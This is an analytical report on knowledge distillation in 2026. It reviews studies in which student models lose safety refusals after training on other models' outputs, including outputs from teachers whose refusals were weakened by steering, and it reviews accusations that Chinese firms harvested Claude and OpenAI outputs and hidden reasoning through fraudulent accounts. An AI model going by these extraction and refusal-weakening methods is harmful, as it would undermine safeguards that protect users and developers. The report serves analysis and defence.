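In some experiments, models became less safe after training on another model's outputs. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained student models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini in the hope of making them safer. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, worked on o1-mini 3.1 per cent of the time. After training, the rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent for the student Gemma-2-2B, and from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent for Llama-3-8B, a change small enough to be due to chance. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) found that a student of a medical model gave unsafe answers to 86 per cent of 50 test prompts, compared with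 66 per cent for the teacher and 46 per cent for the student's original model.

Training a student model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on benign tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The format of the prompts contributed to this increase in compliance.

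In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the training from the effect of the teacher. They weakened a teacher's refusals by shifting its activations away from the direction associated with refusing. The teacher then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and they trained a copy of the original model on the usable answers. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer to 100 harmful requests.

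| State of the teacher's refusals | Llama-2-7B teacher | Llama-2-7B student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Shift of 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Shift of 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Shift of 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

Each student started as a copy of the intact teacher, so the first row also shows the students' rates before training. Training on harmless answers from an intact teacher barely changed these rates, but training on harmless answers from a weakened teacher made the Qwen student comply with up to 60 per cent of harmful requests. The largest Llama figure is less reliable because 19 per cent of that teacher's outputs were garbled.

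The first row is consistent with the studies in which students became less safe. A model has little to change when it trains on answers much like its own, while answers from another model may move it further from its earlier behaviour. König and colleagues did not test students from a different family. They also did not shift a teacher's activations in a random direction, so some of the damage might come from disturbing the activations at all rather than from weakening refusals in particular.

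Developers can also transfer safeguards deliberately, though the transfer can be incomplete. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a steering vector made the teacher refuse almost everything, including harmless requests, but the student learned to be safer without becoming overcautious. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on a teacher's reasoning about safety and found that they remained less safe than the teacher. Larger or more capable teachers did not always produce safer students. In *DART* (2026), the student acquired the teacher's reasoning but not the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe. After the full procedure, which included a repair stage, the model was more accurate and less toxic than the baseline.

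These measurements come mostly from small models, many trained with LoRA, so they are weak evidence about the large commercial students Anthropic had in mind. A direct test would measure one student's refusals before training, after training on a rival's answers, and after training on the same number of answers from another source, such as people. The last comparison is needed because any fine-tuning might weaken refusals. Testing only the released product would not show how distillation affected refusals, because the developer may have added safety training afterward or may never have wanted the model to refuse.

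## Evidence from commercial AI systems

A company that sells access to a language model can see what its customers ask, but it usually can't see what they do with the answers. In 2026 several American companies accused Chinese rivals of collecting answers on a huge scale to train their own models. The accusers' records are good evidence that somebody sent the queries, but much weaker evidence of how much the answers improved the rivals' models, because only the rivals could compare a model trained on the answers with one trained without them.

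### Anthropic's counts

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, and its requests focused on writing software and using tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for more than 3.4 million, and its requests also covered data analysis, images and operating a computer.

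DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges. It asked Claude for step-by-step reasoning and for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions. In some requests it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so DeepSeek obtained Claude's evaluations as well as its answers.

Anthropic was highly confident about who was responsible. Technical details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of others matched MiniMax's published product plans. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If the attribution is right, MiniMax clearly valued the answers.

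In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, in a letter to US senators (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The letter covered 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

The much larger figure of about 190 million exchanges comes from Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, and is the sum of separate counts for five companies.

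| Company | February account | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who queried most heavily. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged roughly 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with 250,000 for Moonshot. Alibaba's June and September counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

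The exchanges also had different purposes. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over one ten-day period to Zhipu, and in most of them Claude was tidying up text that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them Claude's answers. Anthropic found that Moonshot had kept at least some of these answers for training. Counts can also be too low, because SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which would not show up as SenseTime's queries.

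Anthropic had direct evidence about training in at least one case, because SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor its training runs. Anthropic also wrote that, in its own research, fewer exchanges than these companies had collected were enough for a significant gain in ability. It published no supporting measurements, so outsiders can't tell how large the gain was or what kind of student it tested.

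### The US government and OpenAI

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already accused China in an April memo of a deliberate campaign to extract the abilities of American models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

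Some of the claims go beyond query counts and connect the answers to particular products. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek used the data to train its V3 and R1 models, and that Moonshot used answers from GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. They also linked MiniMax's M2 and StepFun's Step 4 to data from American models.

On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort, first seen in early July, to obtain its models' protected reasoning. This is the working that a model produces before its answer, and OpenAI hides it from users. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic had separately accused Moonshot of seeking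 Claude's reasoning, which makes OpenAI's claim more plausible. But the two accusations may not be fully independent, because Anthropic shares technical information about such campaigns with other AI companies.

### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the advisory the next day, saying that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The Chinese business magazine Caixin reported the same position in *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (Caixin, 2026), its story on Anthropic's September report.

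Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment on the June accusation when the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese AI. In September, Anthropic also named SenseTime.

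The ministry's second point is not really in dispute, since Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate and says that leading laboratories routinely use it on their own models. Anthropic objects to companies doing this covertly with someone else's model. Fortune (2026) likewise framed the February dispute as a question of where theft ends and standard practice begins. Whether the companies had permission matters a great deal legally, but it does not affect how much a student model learns from an answer.

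Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. The accused companies would lose credit for their research if people believed their models were mostly copies. Neither side has released the records that would let an outsider settle the matter.

### What 16 million exchanges could teach

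If each of the 16 million exchanges described in Anthropic's February account contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. That would be about 0.2 per cent of the general text used to pretrain a model on 15 trillion tokens. Both the 2,000 and 15 trillion figures are assumptions made for illustration.

Thirty-two billion tokens is a lot for fine-tuning. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by the independent research group Epoch AI, estimates that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model.

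The total number of tokens depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would mean an average of about 7,700 tokens in each of its 13 million exchanges. Long programming tasks could easily use that many, though a developer may not want to train on every token.

Even a small number of exchanges can matter. At 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only 0.3 billion tokens, but they number more than 160 times the 920 examples that were enough to make Qwen2.5-32B much better at competition mathematics. The benefit depends on what the student could already do, which answers the developer kept and what other training followed, none of which can be inferred from the number of exchanges.

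### Is distillation the core of these companies' strategy?

The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A company that runs such a campaign presumably values distillation, but it could still owe most of its model's ability to its own pretraining, research and reinforcement learning.

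The advisory's account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so neither model can have contributed to it. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have combined evidence from different periods. Either way, the list can't explain the original R1's success.

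The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data. The omission makes the model look cheaper than it was, but it doesn't show how much of the data came from American models.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* supports the agencies' view. The American think tank examined Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that distillation had become essential to the rise of Chinese models, with step-by-step reasoning as the main target. Such papers can be evidence that Chinese researchers study the technique seriously and intend to use it, but not of how a particular commercial model would have turned out without it.

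A company that mostly copies others should need fewer experiments, so it should be able to put a larger share of its computing budget into the final training run, which produces the finished model. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending on computing when they prepared to go public. Epoch AI estimated that their final training runs took less than half of this spending, as was also the case at a third company. MiniMax's share was higher than the third company's, as one would expect if it was catching up by learning from others, but Z.ai's was not. Epoch AI considers three companies too few for a conclusion. Some of the experiments may also have used answers from American models, so a large research budget doesn't prove that a company worked independently.

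Three months before the advisory, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) described a smaller role for distillation. Its author works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models. According to the paper, developers use another model's answers mostly to prepare a student for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the big gains come from the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's published account of R1 also gives reinforcement learning the central role.

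However, the two stages are hard to separate. Anthropic reported that some companies used Claude to generate tasks for reinforcement learning and that DeepSeek used it as a grader. It also reported that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and research new model designs. A student could therefore depend heavily on a rival's model even if it rarely trained on that model's answers, so how independent a company looks depends on what one counts.

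### Estimates of the contribution

Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up for a shortage of computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could make a company's computing several times more effective, but probably not ten times. If distillation made it four times as effective, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would perform as if it had two-fifths.

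The evidence for this estimate is patchy. After learning from R1, Qwen models needed far less pretraining to reach a given score on a mathematics test, in some cases less than a hundredth as much. On difficult science questions, the reduction was only several-fold. A broader comparison comes from Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the reduction due to distillation in that case.

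In another example, people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the distilled GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. The several-fold estimate is the best available, but it is an informed guess, because these comparisons measure savings in different things (pretraining, tokens and model size) and none involves a company that had to collect its data from a rival.

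In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, OpenAI argued that protecting its models' exact reasoning matters for cybersecurity and reported a more controlled experiment. OpenAI trained students from the same base model on either the teacher's exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that users see, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) explains in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战*. The students trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Their advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

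This experiment is good evidence that hidden reasoning contains something useful that a summary leaves out. It doesn't measure the whole benefit of distillation, since both groups learned from OpenAI's models. OpenAI also had perfect access to the reasoning, while an outsider may get only part of it or a version the model has reconstructed, in which case the experiment is closer to a best case for the student than to what any rival achieved.

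### The gap between open and closed models

If distillation worked very well, models that learned from the leaders should stay close behind them. Most of the accused companies publish the parameters of at least some of their models, so researchers often use the gap between these "open-weight" models and closed ones as a rough guide to how well distillation works. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

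That estimate dates from May, and the gap varies by task. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

A four-month gap usually means that the leaders had the followers' current score four months ago, not that the followers will reach the leaders' present level in four months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps and notes that the second requires a forecast. If the leaders speed up, the followers could need much longer than four months.

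Distillation would explain a short gap, since a company can start collecting answers as soon as a rival releases a model. But the gap would also be short if companies quickly reproduced one another's published ideas, hired one another's staff or did good research. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

Tests may overstate the abilities of distilled models. The White House memo claimed that such models appear comparable to the original on selected tests but don't match its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. This example doesn't refute the accusation of distillation, because a student can surpass its teacher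 at a particular skill if it also learns from the task itself. But it is evidence against the idea that a distilled model must be worse than the original.

### Law and enforcement

The clearest legal objection is breach of contract. Anthropic says the campaigns violated its terms of service and its restrictions on where customers can use Claude. But a contract generally binds only the people who accept it, so it may not cover a company that buys transcripts from someone else. Winning and enforcing a judgment against a company in China would also be difficult. Fraud in opening or paying for an account can be illegal whatever the customer does with the answers.

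Copyright is less promising for the companies. A federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter in 2025 that US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a developer would struggle to claim copyright in text that its model wrote by itself. Copyright also doesn't cover methods or skills, which are what a student is supposed to learn.

In November OpenAI called on Congress to legislate and to strengthen export controls, according to 新智元. Meanwhile the companies have relied mainly on their own measures. OpenAI was closing thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. It also made its models' reasoning harder to extract. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to obtain reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

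These defences have drawbacks for ordinary customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning, because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly change their answers when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful as training data. A customer who was wrongly suspected would also get altered answers, and might have no way of knowing.
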